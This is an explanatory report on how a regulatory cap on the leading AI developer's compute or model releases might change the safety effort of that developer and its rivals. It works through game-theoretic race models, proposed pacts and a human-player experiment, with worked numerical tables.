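# Capping the Leading AI Developer: Effects on the Safety Effort of Rivals and of the Leader

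## What it means to cap the leading AI developer

A cap on the leading AI developer is a rule that limits how much computing power the company with the most capable AI systems may use, or when and to whom it may release a model. Caps are usually meant to improve safety. Advanced models carry risks of misuse and loss of human control, and slowing the leader would give researchers and governments more time to address them. But a cap also affects the leader's rivals, which may slow down in turn or see an opening and speed up. The leader itself may put more or less effort into safety under a cap.

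Capping the leading developer is part of a wider debate about slowing AI, which intensified in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, one of the leading developers, called for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress. Both proposals would slow the whole frontier together. A cap on the leader alone is narrower, and it is much less obvious how the other companies would respond.

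### Why a developer may trade safety for speed

Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models, is the main resource an AI company has to divide among its activities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) sorts the uses of compute into serving customers, capability research (training stronger models) and safety research (making models less likely to cause harm). All three draw on the same chips, so safety effort (the compute, staff and time that go into lowering the chance of serious harm) takes up resources the company could have used to get ahead.

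The company also bears only part of the danger from speeding up. In Gan's model, a lab that speeds up keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier, including better odds of commercial leadership. A catastrophe would wipe out every lab's stake, but each lab counts only its own share of that loss. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pressure in the market, where a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures anyway, but the report finds little evidence on how well these work over the long term.

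Faster development can reduce safety work even if developers move no chips away from it. If a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, or to use it in their own work, before the next one replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make this argument against those who want their country to build human-level AI first. They also report the reply that safety researchers need capable systems to study, so slower development would slow safety research too.

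### How a rival responds

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign payoffs to a leader and a rival that can each race or go slow. If both firms go slow, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, because of the added risk of catastrophe. Only the order of these numbers matters.

A firm's *best response* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other firm does. With these payoffs the best response is always to race, since racing yields 4 rather than 3 if the other firm goes slow, and 1 rather than 0 if it races. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no firm gains by changing only its own choice. The only equilibrium here is for both firms to race, although both would prefer that both went slow. If a regulator forces the leader to go slow, the rival still races, and its payoff rises from 1 to 4.

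Changing a single payoff in the table is enough to change that answer.

| Payoffs | Rival's best response to a racing leader | Rival's best response to a slow leader | Speeds are |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Race (1 beats 0) | Race (4 beats 3) | Neither |
| Racing alone pays 2.5 instead of 4 | Race (1 beats 0) | Go slow (3 beats 2.5) | Strategic complements |
| Both racing pays −1 instead of 1 | Go slow (0 beats −1) | Race (4 beats 3) | Strategic substitutes |

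*Strategic complements* are choices that move together, so if one developer slows, its rival's best response is to slow too. This could hold if racing alone is still dangerous and brings only a modest prize. A cap on the leader then slows the rival as well. *Strategic substitutes* are choices that move in opposite directions. If a joint race is so dangerous that a rival prefers to stay out of it, a cap on the leader removes the rival's reason for holding back, and the rival races in the leader's place.

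The same terms apply to safety effort, and to firms that choose a speed on a continuous scale. Both cases can occur in the same model. In Gan's model, when one lab holds back, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the commercial prize.

### What a cap can limit

A compute cap may apply to everything a developer runs or only to some uses. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) considers limits on the total number of operations a developer may perform in a given period and on the hardware it may own. It estimates that even a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or a limit of eight high-end chips, would have ruled out only about half of the algorithmic innovations in its catalogue. A limit near either level would stop a company from training a large modern model, but a capped leader could still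 find better methods, which anyone who learned of them could also use.

The effect of a cap also depends on how the developer uses the compute freed from capability research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes two pauses that halt capability research completely, one that gives all compute to customers and one that moves the freed compute to safety research. In Gan's example, a lab starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent in customer service. The first pause would cut safety research to zero, while the second would raise it to 55 percent. A third design sets minimum shares. The forecasting group AI Futures Project has suggested at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models stronger.

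A deployment cap limits whether, when or to whom a developer may release a model. It may not affect internal development, because a company can train a model and use it in its own laboratory without releasing it. Leading companies already have internal systems more capable than those the public can use, as Bengio and colleagues note. After endorsing Amodei's call, Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

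A release ban might even speed up research for a while. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a company filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Chips that no longer serve a banned model could presumably help train its successor. Lost revenue would slow research, and under a long ban this effect might well be larger.

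Withheld models are also harder for rivals to see. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms whose capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment. A longer hidden period lets a firm build a larger lead before the other can react, and makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. A deployment cap on the leader lengthens this period unless inspectors report what the company has built.

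### Whom a cap binds

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and its nearest rival has 60. A regulator can cap the leader in several ways, which give the rival different incentives.

One way to cap the leading developer is to name the company, as the June 2026 order did when it took Anthropic's best models offline. If the regulator holds the named leader to 70 units, the rival is allowed to grow past 70 without limit until someone issues a new order.

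A regulator could instead set the cap relative to the second-placed firm, say at 110 percent of its compute. If the rival uses 60 units, the leader may use 66. If the rival grows to 80, the leader's cap rises to 88, so a leader that uses its full allowance stays 10 percent ahead however many chips the rival buys. This weakens the rival's reason to expand. It also gives the leader a reason to want a stronger competitor, since the rival's growth raises the leader's own cap.

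An absolute threshold of 80 units applies to every developer, but the leader reaches it first. The rival can grow freely from 60 to 80, after which the rule binds both. The rule therefore caps only the leader until the rival catches up, which may not take long. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. A required waiting period before a developer can use a stronger model to help build the next one also binds the leader first if a capability level triggers it. Bengio and colleagues warn that thresholds based on training compute lose force as developers improve models by using more compute when the model answers a question.

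### Three measures of safety

"More safety" can mean more safety effort, a larger safety share (safety effort as a fraction of a developer's total resources) or a lower probability of disaster. A cap can improve one of these while worsening another.

Suppose the leader uses 10 of its 100 units for safety, and a cap then cuts it to 50 units, of which it uses 8 for safety. Its safety effort falls by a fifth, while its safety share rises from 10 to 16 percent. The rival, which was using 6 of its 60 units for safety, buys 20 of the units the leader gave up and puts them all into capability research. Its safety effort is unchanged, and its safety share drops from 10 to 7.5 percent. Across the two firms, safety effort falls from 16 units to 14 while the safety share rises from 10 to nearly 11 percent, so a regulator and a critic could reach opposite conclusions about the cap depending on which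 measure they use.

Growth in compute adds to the confusion between the share of compute used for safety and the amount. In Gan's allocation paper, compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent safety share provides twice as much safety compute after half a year. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured up to then for research on controlling superhuman AI, a fixed amount that would become a smaller share as its total compute grew. The company did not keep the promise, according to press reports cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

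The likelihood of a disaster depends on more than the amount or share of safety effort. In the race paper, Gan raises the safety share of three racing labs from 5 to 25 percent of their compute. The labs respond by moving all their remaining compute into capability research, raising its share from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4.1 percent. These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The model also probably overstates the labs' reaction, because their payoffs leave out customer revenue, so they lose nothing by abandoning customers.

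Risk can also change while safety effort stays the same. Gan distinguishes between the risk of using a model, which accumulates each month, and the risk of training a stronger one, which comes with each gain in capability. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each gain, but it also means more months of exposure at each capability level. In Gan's calibration, the extra knowledge reduces risk by more than the extra exposure adds, so delay lowers the total. If safety research produced no knowledge, the same delay would raise it.

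### How a cap on the leader reaches its rivals

A cap affects rivals most directly by changing their chance of winning. In Gan's contest, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the commercial prize, and each rival has a 22 or 23 percent chance. A cap that erased the lead would give each of the three a one-in-three chance. A rival's effort, however, depends on how much an *additional* month of speed or unit of safety would then change its odds, so better odds do not necessarily lead to more effort.

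If a compute cap forces the leader to stop buying chips while demand exceeds supply, its rivals may also be able to buy more chips or pay less for them. The competitive pressures already described suggest that rivals would spend much of the savings on capability research, though they might spend some on safety. A deployment cap that left the leader's chip orders unchanged would not have this effect.

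Rivals also borrow the leader's safety research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that other companies can adopt safety techniques once a developer publishes them, and that a company pulls others towards responsible practices more strongly when it leads. A cap would therefore give rivals less to copy if it shrinks the leader's safety work, or more if it frees compute for that work. Amodei's evidence is mostly Anthropic's own experience in recruiting, and Anthropic has an interest in concluding that a careful company should lead. The point about published techniques does not depend on who makes it, since any competitor can use a published method.

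Finally, a rival may expect to be capped next. Overtaking the leader is worth less if the cap then passes to whoever is ahead. The rival might slow down just before the cap would apply to it, hide its progress, or hurry to build as much as it can before it is capped. A rival has little reason to fear a cap on a named company unless it expects the regulator to act again, but if the cap is set as a threshold, the rival knows exactly where it would be capped too.

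### Relief or a tighter race

One intuition is that slowing the leader would relieve the pressure on every company, because companies cut corners when they fear being left behind. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a race model in which a firm that cuts safety to improve its chances encourages its competitors to do the same. If that process also works in reverse, a firm that shows restraint would encourage its competitors to follow. Amodei, who defends the value of leading, concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

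The opposing intuition is that a leader can stop and test when the capability gap, the distance between it and its nearest rival, is wide, but not when a competitor is just behind it. A rival that had given up on first place may also start trying again once it comes within reach. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) prefers a monopoly held by a responsible developer to breakneck competition, because society would have time to understand and regulate the technology. The argument depends on the developer being responsible, and it compares one developer with many, which is not quite the same as comparing a wide gap with a narrow one.

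A cap on the leader both slows it and narrows its lead, so both intuitions can be right about the same cap. An experiment with human players gives some idea of how the two effects might combine. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired 338 participants in a race of uncertain length. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more but raised its risk of a setback at the end. Players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and those behind tended to choose it more than those ahead. Applied to a cap, this would mean that a rival takes fewer risks when the leader is held to safe moves, and fewer still as it catches up. The leader, with a smaller lead, would become more willing to take risks wherever the rule still leaves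 it a choice.

The evidence is stronger for the effect of the opponent's last move than for the effect of being ahead, which reached statistical significance in only one of the two fullest analyses and did not hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. Both results came from exploratory work after the experiment's planned hypotheses had failed. Also, a player who chose Unsafe in the game risked only their own winnings, whereas a catastrophe caused by one AI developer would affect its rivals too.

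## A race in which the capability gap sets the level of safety

The experiment with human players gave weak evidence that a leader takes more risks as its lead shrinks. A simple mathematical model of AI races makes the same prediction and quantifies it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system. The paper does not study caps, but in its model the leader's safety depends on the capability gap, which a cap on the leader changes.

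### Capability, safety and enmity

Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could build the system without precautions. It picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the system first. The winner's safety level is the probability that the system works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. A disaster is equally bad for every team.

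Because the score subtracts safety from capability, both have the same unit, and a capability gap of 1 equals the speed a developer would lose by taking full precautions. Nobody knows how long full precautions would delay a developer, but if the delay were a year, the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead would mean a gap of roughly 0.33 to 0.67.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If another team wins safely, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, the loss from seeing another team win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a team considers a rival's victory 40 percent as bad as a disaster. At enmity 0 a team does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

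*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which generalises the model, points out that enmity is high even without hatred when losing would do a team serious harm. Two AI companies on friendly terms could have high enmity if each expected that losing would put it out of business. Enmity compares the harm from losing the race with the harm from a disaster, so a company that came to fear disaster more, with the commercial stakes unchanged, would have lower enmity.

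### Why safety equals the gap divided by enmity

Take two teams that know each other's capability. Let Δ be the capability gap and s the leader's safety level. The rival can stay behind or try to overtake.

If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, so the rival's expected payoff is (1 − e)s. To overtake, it has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions than the leader, which means a safety level just below s − Δ. That is also its expected payoff from winning, because a winner gets 1 with a probability equal to its safety level. The rival is content to stay behind as long as

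(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it picks a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and likewise reason that, at this level, the second team gains too little from winning to justify the extra risk.

They do not state the rival's safety level. The rival never wins, so its safety level matters only as a threat to the leader. The leader stops at Δ/e only if any further precaution would make it lose the race, so the rival's score must be right behind its own. The rival's safety level is therefore lower than the leader's by Δ, at (1 − e)Δ/e. Emery-Xu and colleagues derive the same expression in a different way.

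With a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the rival's is 0.4. The rival's payoff from staying behind is half of 0.8, or 0.4. To win, it would have to set its safety just below 0.4, which would give it no higher a payoff. If the leader raised its safety to 0.9, the rival would set its own just under 0.5 and win, because its payoff from staying behind would be only 0.45.

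The race also has other, more dangerous equilibria. For instance, the rival could choose a safety level of 0.2, which would force the leader down to 0.6. But whatever the leader does, 0.4 leaves the rival at least as well off as 0.2, so the rival has no good reason to choose the lower level. The formula describes the safest equilibrium, which is probably also the most sensible one.

### Closing the gap with a cap

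A compute cap can be represented as a cut in the leader's capability. In the table, the capped developer's capability falls step by step, while enmity stays at 0.5 and the rival's capability stays at 1.0.

| Capped developer's capability | Position | Capped developer's safety | Rival's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.6 ahead | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 1.4 | 0.4 ahead | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
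| 1.2 | 0.2 ahead | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 1.0 | Tied | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 behind | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 behind | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |

A cap that reduces the gap from 0.4 to 0.2 halves the safety of both developers. In a tie, each can win by taking slightly fewer precautions than the other, and they undercut each other until neither takes any. If the cap is strict enough to put the rival ahead, the rival can take precautions and still win. A lead of 0.2 gives it a safety level of 0.4. A graph of the winner's safety against the capped developer's capability would be V-shaped, with its lowest point at the tie.

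The cap does not reduce safety as long as the remaining gap is at least as large as the enmity. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.9 ahead can lose a third of its lead and still take every precaution. Once the gap is below 0.5, each further loss of 0.1 lowers safety by 0.2. With an enmity of 0.25, safety would not start to fall until the gap had shrunk to 0.25, but it would then fall twice as fast.

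The V describes a race between only two developers. With more, the winner's safety depends on the gap between the two most capable, whoever they are. Suppose a third developer has a capability of 0.9. The new leader is then at most 0.1 ahead of its nearest competitor, however far the cap pushes the old leader down, and its safety never rises above 0.2. In that case, a strict cap on one company would make the race more dangerous.

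How a regulator sets the cap matters for the same reason. A cap at 110 percent of the second-placed firm's compute keeps the leader's advantage narrow while the rule lasts. If capability tracks compute at all closely, such a cap holds the race in the part of the V to avoid.

A regulator might instead slow the leader by requiring precautions, such as long tests before release. Suppose the leader is 0.4 ahead and must take every precaution, while the rival can choose its own safety level. The rival can now win with any level below 0.6. It prefers to win with a level just under 0.6, because that is worth almost 0.6 to it, while staying behind a perfectly safe leader is worth 0.5. Both developers take more precautions than before, but the chance of disaster doubles from 20 to about 40 percent because the winner is now the rival, which is less careful than the leader. If the gap were more than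 0.5, the rival would stay behind and the rule would do no harm.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar pattern in a model of two states that must either pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if they race. In some conditions the leading state pauses and the one behind races, because it sees a small chance to overtake. When the two are nearly level and neither fears a catastrophe enough, both race. But the model also allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of victory, and if both states consider that harm great enough, both pause. Such strong fear of catastrophe corresponds to low enmity in the older model, and at low enmity most caps on the leader are harmless.

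Lower enmity could also restore some of the safety lost to a cap. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits, which makes losing the race less bad. If the firms pledge half the prize to causes that each firm values 80 percent as much as keeping the money, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. A leader with a gap of 0.2 then chooses a safety level of 0.72 instead of 0.4, nearly as high as before the cap.

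Not all the evidence supports the V. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a rival becomes less careful as it catches up, and the more careful team wins. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, rivals seemed to become more careful as they caught up, and the winners had chosen the unsafe option more often than the losers. The second difference is less surprising, because the players started level and could only get ahead by taking more risks than their opponent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies a race in which the rival can catch up over time. It also finds that a tie can be safer than a narrow lead, when enmity is high and the rival is capable enough to win by cutting corners.

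### When developers cannot see each other's capability

The V depends on both developers knowing the size of the gap. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know only their own capability. Each team then bases its safety level on its own capability, because it cannot tell whether a competitor is close. For two teams, the safety level is capability divided by (1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1, and the more capable team still wins.

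With an enmity of 0.5, a leader with a capability of 1.4 chooses a safety level of 0.93. If a secret cap lowers its capability to 1.0, equal to the rival's, its safety falls to 0.67. In the open race, the same cap lowered safety from 0.8 to 0. A stricter secret cap doesn't change the winner's safety further, because the rival then wins with a safety level of 0.67, the same level it chooses without the cap. As the secret cap tightens, the winner's safety therefore falls and then levels off, rather than rising again as it does in the open race.

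A real cap would rarely be secret, and the rival would learn something about the leader's strength from an announced one. The formula would then no longer apply, because it assumes that each team has the same beliefs about the other. If the announcement reveals that the two are close, the outcome may be nearer to the tie in the open race. A cap whose exact limit is published could therefore be more dangerous than the loss of compute alone would make it.

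When capabilities are private, the danger comes from weak teams, which cut corners in the hope that their competitors are weaker still. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had a large lead in intercontinental missiles, and Soviet leaders encouraged the belief. The United States responded with a hurried programme, but in 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 such missiles to its own 40. They say openness would have prevented the rush. The example shows that a country can race because it wrongly thinks it is behind, though building up missiles is only loosely comparable to choosing a level of safety.

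Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This has little bearing on caps, because a regulator in that situation could not tell which developer to cap.

### When a small lead does not decide the race

In the original model, the smallest advantage in score guarantees victory, which makes the race a form of all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only the highest wins. Because real research involves luck, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the team with the lower score some chance of winning. They call the importance of the score *decisiveness*, written m. The team with the higher score wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m × margin)), where margin is its lead in score and e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. If m is 0, the winner is random. A margin of 0.1 gives a 60 percent chance of winning when m is 4 and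 a 73 percent chance when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

Each team now weighs a small gain in its chance of winning against the added risk of disaster if it wins. For two equal teams, this gives a safety level of 2/(m × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. The next table shows the solutions to the teams' equations for an enmity of 0.5. Each cell gives the leader's safety, the rival's safety and the chance of disaster, in that order.

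| Capability gap | Any lead decides | m = 10 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80, 0.40, 20% | 0.77, 0.51, 29% | 1.00, 0.84, 4% |
| 0.2 | 0.40, 0.20, 60% | 0.53, 0.41, 51% | 1.00, 0.91, 3% |
| 0 | 0, 0, 100% | 0.40, 0.40, 60% | 1.00, 1.00, 0% |

At m = 10, a cap that closes the gap is still harmful, but much less so than in the original model. At m = 4, it would make the race slightly safer. Cutting corners then gives so little advantage that the leader takes every precaution at any of these gaps, and only the rival is tempted to take risks. As the rival catches up, it has a better chance of winning without cutting corners, so it becomes more careful.

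The case against narrowing the lead depends on how decisive the AI race is, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low when a technology is new and rises as researchers learn what it takes to build it. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American planners to forecast when a bomb would be ready, and the race intensified. By this standard the AI race is probably more decisive than it was a decade ago, because developers now improve on working systems with methods that their competitors also know. It is still hard to estimate m from this.

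Decisiveness also affects whether openness is dangerous. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer when it is below. Openness lets competitors relax when their capabilities are far apart but makes them more reckless when they are close, and the second effect outweighs the first only in a decisive race.

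They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This seems right for AI, since companies in second or third place also release powerful models. When the loser's precautions count towards overall safety, each team bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. In their simulations, the risk of disaster rises as the loser's share of overall safety grows. A cap that lowers the rival's safety, as it would in a decisive race, would then do harm even if the leader always won.

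### A pact that needs a gap of the right size

Developers might also avoid the race by agreement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, examines a deal in which the state that is behind stops its research and the leader shares some technology in return. In the paper's model, two states accumulate discoveries until one reaches "transformative AI", a breakthrough that gives the winner a lasting advantage. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both sides.

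Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the rival an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, the race resumes for good. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, the rival saves the cost of research and receives technology that the leader has already tested, and both have fewer accidents.

Whether the leader and its rival accept a pact depends on the capability gap between them. A rival that is close behind has a good chance of winning and would rather race. A leader that is far ahead expects to win anyway and sees little reason to share. In one worked example, the pact holds only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. The rival defects when the gap is one, and the leader defects when it is three or more. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. The effect requires high stakes in the final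 breakthrough and moderate benefits from the smaller advances before it. If those benefits are low, a rival that is far enough behind stays out of the race with or without a deal. If they are very high, no gap makes a pact possible.

The stakes also affect whether each developer would accept the pact. In the worked example, the harm from losing the race is four times the gain from winning it. When Stafford and Trager reduce that harm to equal the gain, the rival would accept the pact at any capability gap, but the leader would always refuse because it no longer has enough to fear from a race.

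A cap could therefore help a pact or prevent one. In this example, reducing the lead from three discoveries to two would make the leader willing to share, but reducing it to one would make the rival unwilling to stop. A regulator would have to know where the boundary lies, but a discovery in the model has no obvious counterpart in an AI laboratory. A cap that stayed in force might also weaken the deal, since a leader that makes fewer discoveries has less to offer.

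Stafford and Trager do not model safety effort, but they expect a pact to ease the pressure to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this, because a leader with no competitor would have no reason to choose a safety level below 1. A simple payment to the rival often fails where shared technology works, because payments let the gap widen until the rival is no longer a threat. The leader would then stop paying, and a rival that foresees this will not agree to the pact.

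The proposal's historical precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers share civilian nuclear technology with states that give up the bomb. Stafford and Trager argue that the superpowers agreed to share it because several countries were close to building a weapon. They acknowledge studies finding that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance became more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although one of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. An AI pact would carry a similar risk because the shared technology could help a rival that later rejoined the race.

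## A race between firms that split a fixed budget between speed and safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a developer starts with a given capability and gives up some speed to take precautions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. The firms compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of arriving first, and spending on safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes an existential catastrophe, or "doom". A compute cap can be represented in this model as a cut to a firm's resources, after which the firm has to choose between cutting speed and cutting safety.

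### Why more firms means more speed

According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, the model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that a catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one caused it. As more firms enter the race, each shifts resources from safety to speed.

If a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed, extra speed improves that chance more when there are more firms. With two equal firms, a firm that becomes 1 percent faster improves its chance by about 0.5 percent, because its own speed makes up half of the total. With ten equal firms, the same extra speed improves its chance by about 0.9 percent. But a unit of safety effort adds the same amount of safety to a firm's own system however many firms are racing.

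Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry's total speed still rises, and so does the probability of doom once AGI arrives. In Gan's model, too, labs race harder when there are more of them.

The model leaves out two possible responses to a cap. First, its firms can spend resources only on speed or safety, whereas the labs in Gan's model also use compute to serve customers. A real company could therefore respond to a cap by cutting its services and leaving both kinds of research unchanged. Second, firms in the model make their choices once and for all, which is why Fudenberg and Koh class it as static. A rival can plan around an announced cap, but it cannot revise its plan after seeing the leader fall back.

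### The critical market size

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size below which firms can expect to gain from the arrival of AGI, and above which they race even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would give up its chance of winning and would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it "may as well participate", as Dziuda, one of the economists, says in the UChicago Harris summary. This could be why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending heavily to build it.

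Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers doom risk if the market is smaller than the critical size, but raises it if the market is larger.

A simple race model, built for illustration and not taken from the paper, reproduces this pattern. In it, a firm's doom risk equals the share of its budget that it spends on speed. Winning safely is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, and doom is worth −1 to every firm. Firms discount later payoffs at 5 percent a year. A firm that spent everything on speed would need an average of 20 years to build AGI with a small budget and 2 years with a large one.

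| Number of firms | Doom risk, small budgets | Doom risk, large budgets | Average payoff when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% | Positive |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | Zero |
| 4 | 25.9% | 27.0% | Negative |
| 6 | 27.4% | 29.1% | Negative |

The effect of larger budgets changes sign at a critical size of three firms. A firm that wins today gets the value of winning but gives up whatever it could expect if the race went on. Larger budgets bring the end of the race closer, so firms discount that end less. With two firms, the end is good on average, so bringing it closer makes each firm less anxious to win at once. With four firms, winning becomes more urgent as the end approaches, because the end is bad on average for everyone except the winner.

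Firms stay in the race because leaving would make them worse off. With four firms and large budgets, each firm's expected payoff is about −0.08. A firm that dropped out would expect about −0.22, because the other three would keep racing.

The result implies that a compute policy that cuts every firm's resources could raise doom risk in a market with few firms, although AGI would arrive later. In the illustration, a tenfold change in budgets changes the risk by only one to three percentage points, but the size of the effect depends on the choice of payoffs. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can fund both speed and safety. The paper also finds that a cautious public AGI project could help in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, this is partly because it would encourage private firms to be more careful.

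A cap on the leader leaves the number of firms unchanged and cuts the resources of only one. The results in the paper's abstract concern the number of firms and the resources of each. None of them covers a firm with more resources than its rivals, so that case needs a separate calculation.

### A large firm and a small one

The following example is also an illustration and does not come from the paper. The leader has a budget of 1 and its rival has 0.5. A firm with budget R spends x on speed and the rest, R − x, on safety. Its safety effort is also the probability that its system works safely, and its chance of winning is its share of total speed. A firm gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 otherwise. If the other firm's speed is y, the expected payoff is

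x(R − x) / (x + y).

This is highest when x² + 2xy = Ry, so the best response is

x = √(y² + Ry) − y.

The best response rises with y, although it never exceeds half the budget. Speeds are therefore strategic complements. In equilibrium, the leader spends 0.285 on speed and the rival spends 0.188. The next table shows what happens as a cap reduces the leader's budget while the rival's stays at 0.5.

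| Leader's budget | Leader's speed | Leader's safety effort | Rival's speed | Rival's safety effort | Winner's expected safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no cap) | 0.285 | 0.715 | 0.188 | 0.312 | 0.555 |
| 0.75 | 0.229 | 0.521 | 0.180 | 0.320 | 0.433 |
| 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 0.094 | 0.156 | 0.142 | 0.358 | 0.277 |

When a cap brings the leader down to 0.5, the rival's safety effort rises from 0.312 to 0.333. This response is small, since the rival slows by less than a fifth as much as the leader does. The leader's safety effort falls by more than half, from 0.715 to 0.333, and its chance of winning drops from 60 to 50 percent. The winner's expected safety effort, which here is the probability that the race ends without a disaster, falls from 0.555 to 0.333.

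In the race studied by Armstrong and colleagues, a strict enough cap restored safety by giving the rival a comfortable lead. A cap can restore much less safety here. Even if it removed the leader completely, the winner's safety effort could not exceed 0.5, because the rival's entire budget is 0.5.

These results assume that the *amount* of safety effort determines whether a system is safe. If the share of a firm's budget spent on safety determines it instead, the cap barely changes the winner's expected safety share, which falls from 68 to 67 percent. Each firm's payoff is then divided by its own budget, a constant, so the firms choose the same speeds as when the amount matters. The leader's safety share falls from 72 to 67 percent, and the rival's rises from 62 to 67 percent.

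The better measure depends on the kind of safety work. A method for detecting deception takes about the same resources to discover whatever the size of the company, so a company with half the compute would probably discover less. The need for testing and monitoring grows with the number and size of the models a company runs, so a capped leader would have less to test. Real safety programmes include both kinds of work, so the effect of a cap on the leader's budget probably lies between a large loss and no change.

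Without a cap, the rival puts 38 percent of its budget into speed and the leader puts in 28 percent. This also resembles the behaviour in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, where players who were behind tended to take more risks. Once the budgets are equal, both firms put 33 percent into speed, so the smaller firm takes fewer risks than before and the larger one takes more.

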